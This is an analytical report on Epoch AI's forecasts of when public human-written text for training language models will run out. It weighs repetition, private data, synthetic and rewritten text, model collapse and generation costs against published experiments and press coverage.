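The 2022 forecast for high-quality text was roughly right about when datasets would reach a certain size, but it underestimated how much text there was. Its stock of 9 trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens, and Llama 3's training data passed that size in April 2024, within months of both median dates. A year later, Llama 4's 30 trillion tokens also exceeded the top of the estimated range, about 21 trillion. Developers did not run out of good text, because they were training on filtered web pages that the 2022 method had mostly left out.

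### The effect of each assumption

The next table applies the rule, at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, to the main assumptions behind the 2024 forecast. The repetition multipliers compare a stock used several times with one used once. The headline estimate already includes roughly a threefold gain from repetition, so readers can't simply add the table's delays to 2028.

| Assumption | Multiplier | Years moved, by the rule | Shift published by Epoch AI | Source of the multiplier |
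| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered web text counts as high-quality | Stock × 5 | 1.8 later | None | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Repetition, capped at 5 | Stock × 5 | 1.8 later | None | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Repetition, up to 15 | Stock × 15 | 3.1 later | None | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Overtraining, 5 times | Demand × 2.2 | 0.9 earlier | 1 earlier | Villalobos and colleagues |
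| Overtraining, 100 times | Demand × 10 | 2.6 earlier | 3 earlier | Square root of 100 |
| Private data | Stock × 5.9 | 2.0 later | About 1.5 later | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Images, video and audio | Stock × 10 or more | At least 2.6 later | None | Epoch AI |
| Undertraining | None, because it starts after the exhaustion date | 0 | 0 | – |
| Synthetic data | No number in the headline model | – | None | – |

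Raising the cap on repetition from 5 to 15 would delay the projected date by 1.3 years, and allowing no repetition would bring it forward by about as much. Extreme overtraining would move the date more than either change, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

For overtraining, the rule roughly matches the differences between published dates. However, Villalobos and colleagues also give a range of 2025 to 2030 for when the stock runs out under three degrees of overtraining. The 2030 date is presumably for compute-optimal training. If so, the compute-based projection alone has the stock running out two years after the headline median, and fivefold overtraining moves that projection's date by three years instead of one.

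The rule also mispredicts the delay from adding private data. Adding text from closed platforms, instant messages and email to the indexed web raises the raw stock from 510 trillion to about 3,000 trillion tokens. By the rule, that should delay the bottleneck by two years, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate about a year and a half, which corresponds to a multiplier of only 3.7. They may have discounted private messages for quality, since they warn that such text could be much less useful than its token count suggests. In an appendix they nevertheless expect closed platforms alone to delay the bottleneck by "a couple years", while the rule gives one year. They also estimate that messages would enlarge the stock by 50% and add a delay of less than a year, which is consistent with the rule's figure of about five and a half months.

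Estimates for images and video vary more. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI suggests that data other than text might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. In its earlier analysis of scaling to 2030, it estimated that adding images and video would support training runs ten times as large as text alone would. Ten times as much compute needs only 3.2 times as much data, and would delay the projected date by 1.7 years if compute grows fourfold a year. Neither estimate shows that a model learns as much from an image as from the number of text tokens the image is counted as.

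The same rule helps explain why the published 80% interval, from 2026 to 2032, is so wide. Changing only the stock, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, moves the date from early 2027 to late 2029. Changing only the growth rate, across the published range of 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, moves it from mid-2027 to the end of 2029. Uncertainty about demand matters about as much as uncertainty about the stock. A small stock with fast growth gives a date of mid-2026, and a large stock with slow growth gives late 2031. Both combinations are unlikely, so much of the late end of the interval probably comes from the compute-based projection, in which demand flattens.

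### How much text one more year requires

Postponing the date by one year at the 2024 growth rate requires a stock 2.4 times larger. Starting from 300 trillion tokens, a new source would have to add 420 trillion effective tokens to delay the date by one year, and about 1,000 trillion more to delay it by a second year.

Only a very large amount of synthetic text would postpone the projected date by much. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI treats OpenAI's total output in early 2024, about 100 billion tokens a day, as a plausible amount of synthetic text for the company to generate. That is about 37 trillion tokens a year. Even if each token were as useful for training as a token of new human text, a year's output would delay the exhaustion date by only about seven weeks. A delay of a full year would require more than eleven times as much, though the output of OpenAI's models has probably grown a good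 deal since 2024.

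## Where synthetic data appears in the forecasts, and why it stayed out of the headline

Epoch AI's researchers have discussed synthetic data at growing length in every forecast since 2022, but they have never added it to the stock of text or used it to change the date when they expect that stock to run out.

| Publication | Role of synthetic data | Number given for it | Effect on stock or date |
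| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | A limitation of the forecast | None | None |
| Villalobos and colleagues, June 2024 | A possible way round the shortage | OpenAI's output of 100 billion words a day | None |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | A possible extra source by 2030 | Rough cost of generating it | None |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | One of two reasons why data should last until 2030 | Tens of trillions of tokens a year | None |

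### From a limitation to an estimate of output

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues listed synthetic data among the limitations of their paper, because model-generated text could make the stock practically unlimited. They wrote in the accompanying blog post that a more realistic model should include synthetic data, gains in data efficiency, and other technical and economic factors. They offered little evidence about synthetic data beyond a footnote saying that people had already trained language models on it.

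The only number from 2022 that could reflect synthetic data is the staff poll's estimate of a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040. This estimate is the geometric mean of the answers, which gives low answers more weight than an ordinary average does. Answers of 5%, 20% and 80%, for example, would have a geometric mean of 20% and an ordinary average of 35%. The question also covered all of machine learning, not only language models.

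In the same post, the median exhaustion date for low-quality text was 2032 or 2040, depending on how the researchers projected demand. If the staff had expected a slowdown as soon as the text ran out, they would have put the chance much higher than 20%. They presumably thought developers would find a way around the shortage, and synthetic data was one possibility. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, was even more optimistic. According to Villalobos and colleagues, he estimated in 2023 a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data.

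In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues calculated the exhaustion date before discussing ways around the shortage. They reported that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than four times the size of the largest training datasets at the time. However, they considered the evidence on training with synthetic text mixed, and they did not add OpenAI's output to the stock.

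They still called self-generated data "viable and promising" and expected developers to adopt other sources before public human text ran out. They acknowledged that their arguments about these sources were mostly qualitative. The paper therefore gives a numerical forecast of when human text will run out, but no numbers for their prediction that this will probably not stop progress.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* devoted a section to synthetic data. Its main argument is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. This is clearest in mathematics and programming, but Epoch AI thought it might also hold in other fields, since judging whether a research paper is good is usually easier than writing one. It pointed to AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at or above human expert level by playing only against itself. Meta had also used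 synthetic data to train Llama 3.1 in abilities that are expensive to teach with human examples, such as working with long documents and using software tools.

Epoch AI nevertheless excluded all synthetic data from its range of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens available by 2030, and described this as conservative. The exclusion had little effect on its main conclusion, that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by then, because electricity and chips were the tightest constraints. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 820 trillion tokens, which is within the range. Text alone would not be enough, since Epoch AI estimated the whole indexed web would support a run of only 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Without synthetic data, the conclusion depends on images and video supplying the rest.

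In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI for the first time used synthetic data as part of its case that data will last. Under the heading "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might", it expected the shortage to be surmountable with synthetic data and data other than text, such as images and video. Starting from OpenAI's output in early 2024, it calculated that synthetic text could add tens of trillions of tokens a year. It left its estimate of the stock of human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and gave no new date for when that stock would run out.

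Epoch AI also changed the unit of OpenAI's daily output, from 100 billion words to 100 billion tokens. If the figure in words is correct, OpenAI's yearly output is 46 trillion tokens instead of 37 trillion. Adding a year's output to the stock would then delay the exhaustion date by eight and a half weeks instead of seven.

Neither amount could keep datasets growing at their historical rate until 2030. *AI in 2030* gives that rate as 2.7-fold a year. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, datasets would reach about 5,000 trillion tokens by April 2030. Five years of output at 46 trillion tokens a year would provide less than 5% of that. To sustain that growth, developers would need to generate far more text or make heavy use of images and video.

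Reinforcement learning could also slow the growth in demand for human text. In a footnote, Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way using tens of millions of tokens of human-made data with checkable answers, and that R1 generated trillions of tokens while working out those answers. That is on the order of 100,000 generated tokens for every human one, although the ratio doesn't measure how useful the generated text was.

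### Other reports that use the forecast

Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, has repeated Epoch AI's dates in its annual AI Index without calculating its own. In the 2026 edition, it gives the range of 2026 to 2032 and discusses synthetic data separately. It found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully offset a shortage of real data in pretraining, but saw clearer benefits in later stages of training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

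This assessment has changed little in three editions. The 2024 edition cited research in which performance collapsed when synthetic data replaced real data. A year later, the editors noted that keeping real data in the training set can prevent the collapse, but that adding synthetic data does not necessarily improve a model.

"Fully offset" is a stricter test than a forecast needs. If a synthetic token were worth a third of a human one, 300 trillion synthetic tokens would still add the equivalent of 100 trillion human tokens to the stock. The AI Index therefore doesn't show whether the substitution rate is zero, as the headline forecast implies, or between zero and one.

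The dates also stayed the same when the AI Index gave a faster growth rate for demand. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), training datasets double about every eight months, while the forecast uses nine and a half. At the faster rate, datasets would take about seven months less to grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses synthetic data only qualitatively and excludes it from its figure of 10 trillion high-quality tokens.

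### The reasons the researchers gave

The simplest reason for leaving out synthetic data is that Villalobos and colleagues set out to estimate the amount of public human text, which excludes text generated by models. But their demand curve is based on the full size of training datasets, including any synthetic text. If nearly half the tokens in the largest datasets were synthetic, as in Trinity Large's, counting every token as demand for human text would make the exhaustion date almost nine months too early.

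The researchers also argued that synthetic data reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. If so, its effect on the forecast could well be small. The upper end of their 2022 estimate for public code was 4.2 trillion words, or about 5 trillion tokens. Doubling this with equally useful synthetic code would have added about 5% to the 100 trillion tokens of usable text in the 2024 forecast and delayed the exhaustion date by three weeks.

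This argument has since weakened. By September 2025, Epoch AI reported a widespread belief that the newest leading models relied heavily on synthetic data. It also suggested that language models may be able to judge generated answers in fields where no program can check them. But it was still unsure how far the benefits would extend, because a model may be unable to generate examples of abilities missing from its own training data. In 2026, Stanford HAI still found that the successes of purely synthetic training had not carried over to large general-purpose models.

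Epoch AI's other stated reason was that the evidence was mixed, but it gave token estimates for private messages, images and video, where the evidence was no better. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how long using private text would delay the shortage, even though they considered its use a grave violation of privacy.

The objection is weaker against the 2024 headline than it first seems, because the headline stock also excluded private text, images and video. Villalobos and colleagues left out improvements in training methods too, although they had a published estimate that these cut the compute needed for the same performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude each year. Having an estimate was therefore not enough for inclusion in the headline. Synthetic data was treated differently only in that they gave no estimate of how much it could add.

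The objection is much stronger against the August 2024 analysis, in which Epoch AI added images, video and audio to its range but excluded synthetic data. Epoch AI admitted that there was little research on transfer between kinds of data and that it could not be certain the added data would help language models. It still estimated that an image or a second of video was worth between 2 and 290 tokens, a 145-fold range. An equally wide range for synthetic text could run from a substitution rate of 0.007 to a rate of 1. Because Epoch AI meant the analysis to cover all the data available by 2030, not just human text, it is hard to justify leaving out synthetic data because of uncertainty alone.

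### Reasons that follow from the model

The design of the forecast better explains why synthetic data received no estimate. Researchers can estimate how many messages and videos exist, even without knowing how useful they would be, but the amount of synthetic text depends on how much compute developers choose to use to generate it. In August 2024, Epoch AI wrote that if models could generate good training text in a wide range of fields, developers could produce more whenever they needed it, and data might not limit scaling at all.

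Synthetic data would also make the almost flat supply curve steep. Generating a token and training on one both take compute in proportion to the size of the model. If a developer keeps training at the compute-optimal ratio and always spends the same share of its compute on generating text, its supply of synthetic tokens therefore grows as fast as its dataset. The two curves would cross later or not at all, depending on how useful those tokens are.

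This explains the omission only in part, because the stock of video isn't fixed either. Villalobos and colleagues counted the video already online, and they could likewise have estimated how much text models had already generated. Epoch AI did something similar in 2025 using OpenAI's output. Although no single total for synthetic data can hold for every year, a forecaster can give one for a particular year and level of spending.

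Another reason for leaving synthetic data out of the headline forecast, which Villalobos and colleagues partly state, is that there is no agreed rate for substituting it for human text. They wrote that a better understanding of data quality could make it possible to quantify the benefits of synthetic data. The forecast can't account for this uncertainty just by widening its interval, because its log-normal distributions allow only positive values. That works for the number of web pages, but the value of a synthetic token could be zero, or even negative if training on it makes the model worse. A forecaster could use a different distribution, but would then have to judge how likely the harmful cases are.

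### AI-written pages in the stock of human text

Some synthetic text gets into the stock anyway, because people publish AI-written pages on the web and crawlers copy them. The formula Villalobos and colleagues used for the raw stock has no term for who or what wrote the text, so an AI-written page that passes the quality filter counts as much as a human-written one. Its implied substitution rate is one, while the implied rate for text that a developer generates and labels as synthetic is zero.

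The cross-check based on internet users avoids this problem, because Villalobos and colleagues explicitly excluded AI-generated text from it.

AI-written pages probably had little effect on the 2024 estimate. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a year and a half earlier, and the figures for text per page came from crawls made between 2013 and 2021. If all of OpenAI's output had been published, its 46 trillion tokens a year would have equalled 9% to 25% of the 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens that people uploaded to the internet in 2024. Most of this output was probably answers to individual users, who published only a small part of it.

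The AI-written share rises as old pages disappear and new ones replace them. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, while Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size. Suppose new pages replace a fraction r of the index each year, and AI writes a fraction a of the new pages. After n years, the AI-written share of the index is

a × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

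The table shows the results for the highest replacement rate, 16% a year, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The shares of new pages are illustrative. The last column shows how much earlier the exhaustion date would come if a forecaster removed the 2028 share from the stock and left demand unchanged.

| AI-written share of new pages | Share of the index in May 2024 | Share of the index in November 2028 | Shift in the exhaustion date |
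| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 6% | 16% | 2 months earlier |
| 50% | 12% | 32% | 5 months earlier |
| 100% | 23% | 65% | 14 months earlier |

If new pages replaced only 2% of the index a year, AI-written pages would make up at most 11% of it by late 2028, even if AI wrote every new page. The table also overstates the loss of human text, because Common Crawl's archive keeps copies of pages that have disappeared from the live web.

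The effect on the date could be smaller still because training datasets also contain AI-written pages. If these pages made up the same share of the datasets and the stock, removing them from both would leave the exhaustion date unchanged. The date would move only if developers were better or worse at filtering them out than the forecast assumes. The forecast bases its estimate of how much web text is usable on experiments published in 2023, which used crawls with few AI-written pages. Filters that favour text a language model can easily predict might keep a larger share of AI-written pages than of human ones, since language models tend to produce predictable text.

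Future estimates could have the opposite problem. The 2024 forecast assumes that the stock grows by at most 10% a year. If AI-written pages raised measured growth to 20%, the stock would appear about 40% larger after four years than with 10% growth. A forecaster who counted the whole stock as human text would put the exhaustion date about five months too late.

### How the press reported the dates

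Villalobos and colleagues limited their forecast to public human text and assumed that current trends would continue. News reports have often left out one or both of these qualifications. Fortune (2025) reported in January that technology companies would run out of publicly available content for training language models between 2028 and 2032. The published range begins in 2026, and 2028 is the median. Fortune also presented the forecast as only "slightly more conservative" than Elon Musk's claim that this content had already run out in 2024, although only the forecast was conditional.

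By October 2025, the Independent had run an article headlined "AI Has Run Out of Training Data, Warns Data Chief". It was about Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, who had said on a podcast, "We've already run out of data." Raphael went on to ask how much human data developers could still include if all the data were synthetic. In a blog post about the article, ArnoldIT's *AI and Data Exhaustion* (2025), the blogger was less cautious and told readers to expect "exponential hallucinations".

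The disclosed dataset sizes were still far below the estimated effective stock, so they don't support the claim that public text had run out by then. Raphael may have been thinking only of the best text, or of data that developers don't disclose. Stanford HAI reports that leading AI researchers have made a similar claim about high-quality human text and web data, often called "peak data".

Even careful summaries can change what the forecast covers. In a passage quoted by the blogger Durner, the 2025 AI Index gives 2026 to 2032 as the period when developers will fully use "the current stock of training data". That term also covers images, private messages and synthetic text, none of which are in the forecast's stock. Durner cites the revised dates under the heading of a "myth" about data running out, while The Living Library, responding to the same range in a commentary on the 2026 edition,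 suggests that AI progress may be approaching a "structural ceiling".

Villalobos and colleagues explicitly warned against reading the date as the end of progress, but the title of their 2024 paper probably encouraged that reading. The main title is "Will we run out of data?", and only the subtitle specifies human-generated data.

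## What including synthetic data would require

To include synthetic data, a forecaster would multiply the stock of human text by one more factor:

effective stock = human stock × (1 + s × g)

Here g is the number of synthetic tokens per human token, and s is the substitution rate, averaged over all the synthetic tokens. If developers generate two synthetic tokens for every human one, and each is worth half a human token, then s × g is 1 and the stock doubles. With s = 0, the formula gives the headline stock.

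Most experiments report the synthetic share of a training mixture instead of g. A share p corresponds to g = p/(1 − p), so a mixture with one third synthetic text has g = 0.5 and one with two thirds has g = 2.

The forecaster also has to decide whether to multiply the stock of usable human text, about 100 trillion tokens, or the effective stock, which counts repetition and is 300 trillion. Adding 200 trillion synthetic tokens at half value is equivalent to adding 100 trillion human tokens. If developers can repeat synthetic text as often as human text, this doubles the effective stock to 600 trillion. If they can use each synthetic token only once, the total is 400 trillion. The lower figure may be more realistic for rewritten text, because a rewrite already repeats the facts in the original.

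The substitution rate probably falls as g rises. Rewriting a page once can explain its contents in a new way, but by the twentieth rewrite there is little left to add. Text that a model writes from scratch has a similar problem, because the model tends to repeat its most likely phrasings and examples.

How fast s falls as g grows matters more than its value at any one point. If s equals 1/√g, then at 100 synthetic tokens per human token, each synthetic token is worth 0.1 human tokens. The effective stock is then 11 times the human stock, and generating more text always increases it. If s is instead inversely proportional to g, s × g stays constant however much text developers generate, so the effective stock has a ceiling and the forecast still has an exhaustion date.

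### Rewritten human text

The best evidence is for rewriting existing web text. Kang and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters rewrite web pages, either in clear, encyclopaedia-like English or as questions and answers. They then trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, rewritten text or both. With the larger amounts of data, models trained on a mixture with one third rewritten text needed a fifth to a tenth as many tokens to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone.

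Taken literally, this result implies a substitution rate between 13 and 28. But models trained only on rewritten text did no better than models trained only on web text, which implies a rate of at most about 1. No single rate fits both results.

The high values probably reflect the poor quality of the web text more than the quality of the rewrites. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, so rewriting also cleaned them up. The forecast's stock already excludes the worst 60% to 90% of web text, so a synthetic token should be worth less compared with what remains. The same caution applies to *BeyondWeb* (2025), in which DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports that its synthetic data made training 7.7 times faster than lightly filtered web text did.

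In a finer search, Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text was around 30%. A larger share could make sense for a developer who has run out of human text, because each synthetic token would then replace a repeated human token rather than a fresh one, as it did in the experiment.

The developers of Kimi K2 compared rewriting with repetition by training an early version of their model on a set of factual texts in three ways and testing it on short factual questions. Ten passes over the original texts gave 23.8% correct answers. Ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. Rewriting beat repetition even at about ten synthetic tokens per human token. The comparison doesn't give a value for s, because the developers didn't include a model trained on ten times as much fresh human text. For their larger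 collections, they rewrote each text at most twice.

Rewriting could also make use of pages that the forecast discards. In one experiment, the DatologyAI researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of them high-quality web text. The models averaged 45.6% on 14 tests when the other half was low-quality web text, 48.6% when it was rewritten low-quality text, and 49.2% when it was a rewritten version of the high-quality half.

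About 400 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web are on pages that fail the forecast's quality filter. Rewriting each of these pages once, at the same length, would give four synthetic tokens per usable human token. Many of the pages are probably advertisements or near-copies with little worth rewriting, so 4 is a generous estimate of g from this source.

### Measuring how fast rewrites lose value

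Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, came closest to measuring s. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens of fresh text, and added either repeats or up to 16 paraphrases of each document. They fitted a loss formula to the runs on fresh text alone, then calculated how much each added token in the other runs must have been worth to produce the observed loss.

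The results fit the same kind of curve as the repetition law:

s = (R\*/g) × (1 − e^(−g/R\*))

As with repetition, the gain is limited, because s × g can never exceed R\*. Here, however, R\* shrinks as models get larger and as the amount of human text per parameter rises. The table applies the fitted constants to models with 20 human tokens per parameter.

| Model size | s at g = 1 | s at g = 10 | Limit of s × g |
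| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 0.94 | 0.55 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

For the 600-million-parameter model, unlimited paraphrasing is equivalent to having 70% more human text, which would delay the exhaustion date by about seven months. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it is equivalent to having 3% more. Qin and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing stops helping at about that size.

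If their law held at the scale of the forecast, the headline's substitution rate of zero would be almost correct, and the gain from repeating data would nearly disappear. For a model trained on 100 trillion distinct tokens at the compute-optimal ratio, repeats would add only about 10%. That smaller gain would move the exhaustion date more than a year earlier. Neither conclusion is reliable, because such a model would have 5 trillion parameters, over 8,000 times as many as the largest model in the experiments.

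Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained versions of a much larger model, with 22 billion parameters, on educational web pages mixed with different shares of rewrites, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The rewriter had 1.7 billion parameters. The average loss over 16 kinds of text was 1.061 bits per byte with no rewrites and 0.983 with 32%, the share they had predicted from smaller runs. A lower loss means better predictions. The versions with 50% and 100% rewrites did worse than the one with 32%.

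This is evidence against a cut-off at 7 billion parameters. A rewritten token was on average worth more than the fresh human token it replaced, although the advantage was very uneven:

| Kind of text | No rewrites | 32% rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4, a collection of filtered web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.894 | 0.887 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 |

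Code accounts for a third of the average improvement. The educational web pages were a poor source of code, but the rewriter was trained on collections that included a lot of it, so its rewrites probably carried over some of that knowledge. On ordinary web pages, replacing a third of the human text made almost no difference, so s was about 1 when g was about 0.5.

### When the rewriter has read no more than the model

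In all the experiments so far, the rewriter had trained on far more human text than the model it helped to train. The rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters, for example, had trained on 11 trillion tokens. The experiments therefore can't separate the value of rewriting from the value of the extra human text the rewriter had trained on. When public human text runs out, no developer will have a rewriter trained on much more of it than the new model.

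Roberts and colleagues removed most of this advantage in a second set of experiments, in which they limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on that text. They then used 7 million tokens of examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. Unlike earlier studies, they also counted the compute for rewriting toward each model's budget.

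At every size, the best model trained on a mixture of human and rewritten text beat the best model trained on human text alone. At the largest size, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for 3 passes over the human text to 71% with enough for 24. In the formula, g rose from 0.4 to about 12. Rewrites can therefore be useful even when the rewriter has little outside knowledge to add.

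The gains were shrinking by then. Increasing the budget from 21 to 24 passes lowered the best loss only from about 1.169 to 1.165 bits per byte. Mixtures with rewrites were better than human text alone at every budget for mathematics and code, but for question answering, human text alone was better until the budget exceeded 6 passes.

The result is closer to Qin and colleagues' than it seems. A 3-billion-parameter model with 5 billion human tokens has fewer than two tokens per parameter, and paraphrases are worth more when human text is that scarce. For such a model, Qin and colleagues' formula gives a limit on s × g of about 3.9, compared with 0.09 at 20 tokens per parameter. But the formula also implies that repetition alone should beat paraphrasing alone in this case, which is hard to reconcile with how much the rewrites helped.

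A developer at the exhaustion date would start with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio at which rewriting looks much less valuable. The gain from rewriting was also smaller when Roberts and colleagues used another filtered web collection instead of the educational pages.

### Text written from scratch

Writing from scratch has worked less well in practice than rewriting, though it seems more promising for a forecast because the amount of text doesn't depend on the number of human pages. Kang and colleagues found that training only on model-written textbooks gave a clearly higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks became better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds remained worse. For small models, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

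Much of the benefit of synthetic data may come from condensing existing knowledge. *BeyondWeb* compared Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, with simple summaries of web pages. Models trained on 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion tokens of either kind of synthetic text scored about 47% on average, compared with 45.5% for two passes over the web text. The summaries were written by a much smaller model than the one used for Cosmopedia, with a prompt of three short sentences.

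Another experiment in *BeyondWeb* allows a direct calculation of s. The researchers took 10 billion tokens of web text, had a model with 8 billion parameters write continuations, and trained on 10 billion tokens of each. They compared the result with two alternatives:

| Training text | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 10 billion human tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion human tokens and 10 billion tokens of continuations | 46.2% |
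| 20 billion human tokens | 46.2% |

The continuations were worth as much as fresh human text, so s was 1 at g = 1. But the scores for repeated and fresh text differed by only 0.7 percentage points, so a small random change in one score would change s a lot. The researchers also pointed out that the generator had been trained on far more text than the 20 billion tokens in the experiment, and could have added knowledge that those tokens didn't contain.

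The company's own synthetic data produced a score of 50.4%, well above the result for 20 billion human tokens, so generated text can raise scores on these tests more than a random sample of good web text does. Most of the tests consist of questions, and the company designed its data to include styles that are rare on the web, such as questions and answers. The gain may be smaller for tasks that resemble ordinary web text.

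### Checked solutions

When a developer keeps only the solutions that pass a test, the test adds information about which attempts are right, which may be missing from both the model and its training text. The training data can therefore be better than the model's typical output. In mathematics and programming, s could exceed 1 and might not fall much as g rises, as long as the developer keeps finding new problems of suitable difficulty.

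The problems can also be synthetic. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, extracted mathematical concepts from web pages and used open models to write questions combining concepts from different pages, along with the answers. They then continued training existing models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on up to 4.5 billion tokens of these questions and answers.

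On a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model 71.3%. The researchers fitted curves to the results and extended them:

| Synthetic tokens | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 billion | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion | 83.1% | 82.6% |
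| 4 trillion | 84.4% | 83.2% |

The researchers concluded that improvement slows after about 300 billion tokens, almost 70 times as many as they tested. Their extended curves also predict that the smaller model will overtake the larger one before 1 trillion tokens, which is implausible and suggests that the curves are unreliable so far beyond the tested range.

Even if each of those 300 billion tokens replaced a fresh human one, they would delay the exhaustion date by less than half a day, because the stock of human text is a thousand times larger. Checked solutions may greatly affect what a model can do while hardly affecting when text runs out. To change the date much, a developer would need similarly reliable checks for history, law, conversation and most other subjects people write about.

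### Model collapse

Model collapse is the best-known reason to expect a substitution rate of zero or below. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations.

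Each model made small errors in imitating its training text, and the next model learned those errors too. Rare content disappeared first, because each model rarely generated it, leaving even less of it in the next model's training text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

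Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw away their human data. They trained successive generations of small language models, either replacing the old data with synthetic data each time or adding the synthetic data to everything collected before. The models' loss rose from one generation to the next when the old data was replaced, but not when it was kept.

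They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is at most

first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Keeping the human data therefore prevents a collapse, but the error can still be up to 64% higher than with the human data alone. The proof shows that the damage is limited, which is much weaker than showing that synthetic data has a positive substitution rate.

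Other researchers have argued that even a little synthetic text does harm. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1% was enough to degrade a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple stories. Their own larger experiments mostly contradict this. They estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size, and it was lower for every mixture of human and synthetic text than for web text alone. Only the model-written textbooks showed signs of the predicted damage, especially with small amounts of data.

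The results of Roberts and colleagues are also evidence against a negative rate for mixtures. Their rewriters were trained almost entirely on the same 5 billion tokens as the final models, and rewrites still helped when they outnumbered the original tokens twelve to one. However, both teams tested only one generation. Their experiments don't cover a developer who uses each new model to write most of the training text for the next, even if the human text stays in the mixture.

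### What generation costs

Synthetic text that adds little to training can still be useful if generating it takes little compute. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take to train a model entirely on synthetic text. It assumed that the generator was trained with a tenth of the new model's compute. If both models are compute-optimal and the new one has N parameters, the generator has N/√10, or about a third as many.

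To make up for its lower ability, the generator reasons step by step before it writes, which Epoch AI assumed to cost ten times the usual 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. For D tokens, the two costs are

generation: 10 × 2 × (N/√10) × D ≈ 6.3ND

training: 6ND

The total compute is about 12.3ND, roughly twice what training on human text requires. If developers' compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so they can cover the increase in about that time.

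The estimate assumes that reasoning makes the generator's output as good as that of a model trained with ten times more compute. Epoch AI based this assumption on earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. That evidence concerns the accuracy of answers. Reasoning can help a model derive a result or correct a mistake, but it can't supply facts the model never learned, and it doesn't necessarily make a trillion generated pages as varied as a trillion human ones.

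The assumption also has to hold repeatedly. After one round, the new model generates data for a model trained with ten times more compute again, and reasoning has to provide another tenfold gain. Epoch AI noted that the benefits of using more compute on each output usually level off after one or two orders of magnitude.

If the generator used a hundred times the usual compute per token instead of ten, generation would take about 63ND and the total would be more than eleven times the training compute. Discarding nine out of ten generated texts would have the same effect. The ratio of generation to training was even higher for AlphaGo Zero, where DeepMind used about 100 times more compute on simulated games than on training the model.

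Epoch AI called its calculation very speculative and knew of no successful use of the method in pretraining a leading model. It still expected synthetic data to help overcome a shortage of text.

Rewriting takes far less compute. Roberts and colleagues count 4 FLOP per rewriter parameter for each token, 2 for reading the original and 2 for writing the new version. With their small rewriter, producing 32% of the training text added less than 2% to the compute used to train the 22-billion-parameter model. If the rewriter is as large as the new model, producing and training on a rewritten token takes two thirds more compute than training on a human-written one.

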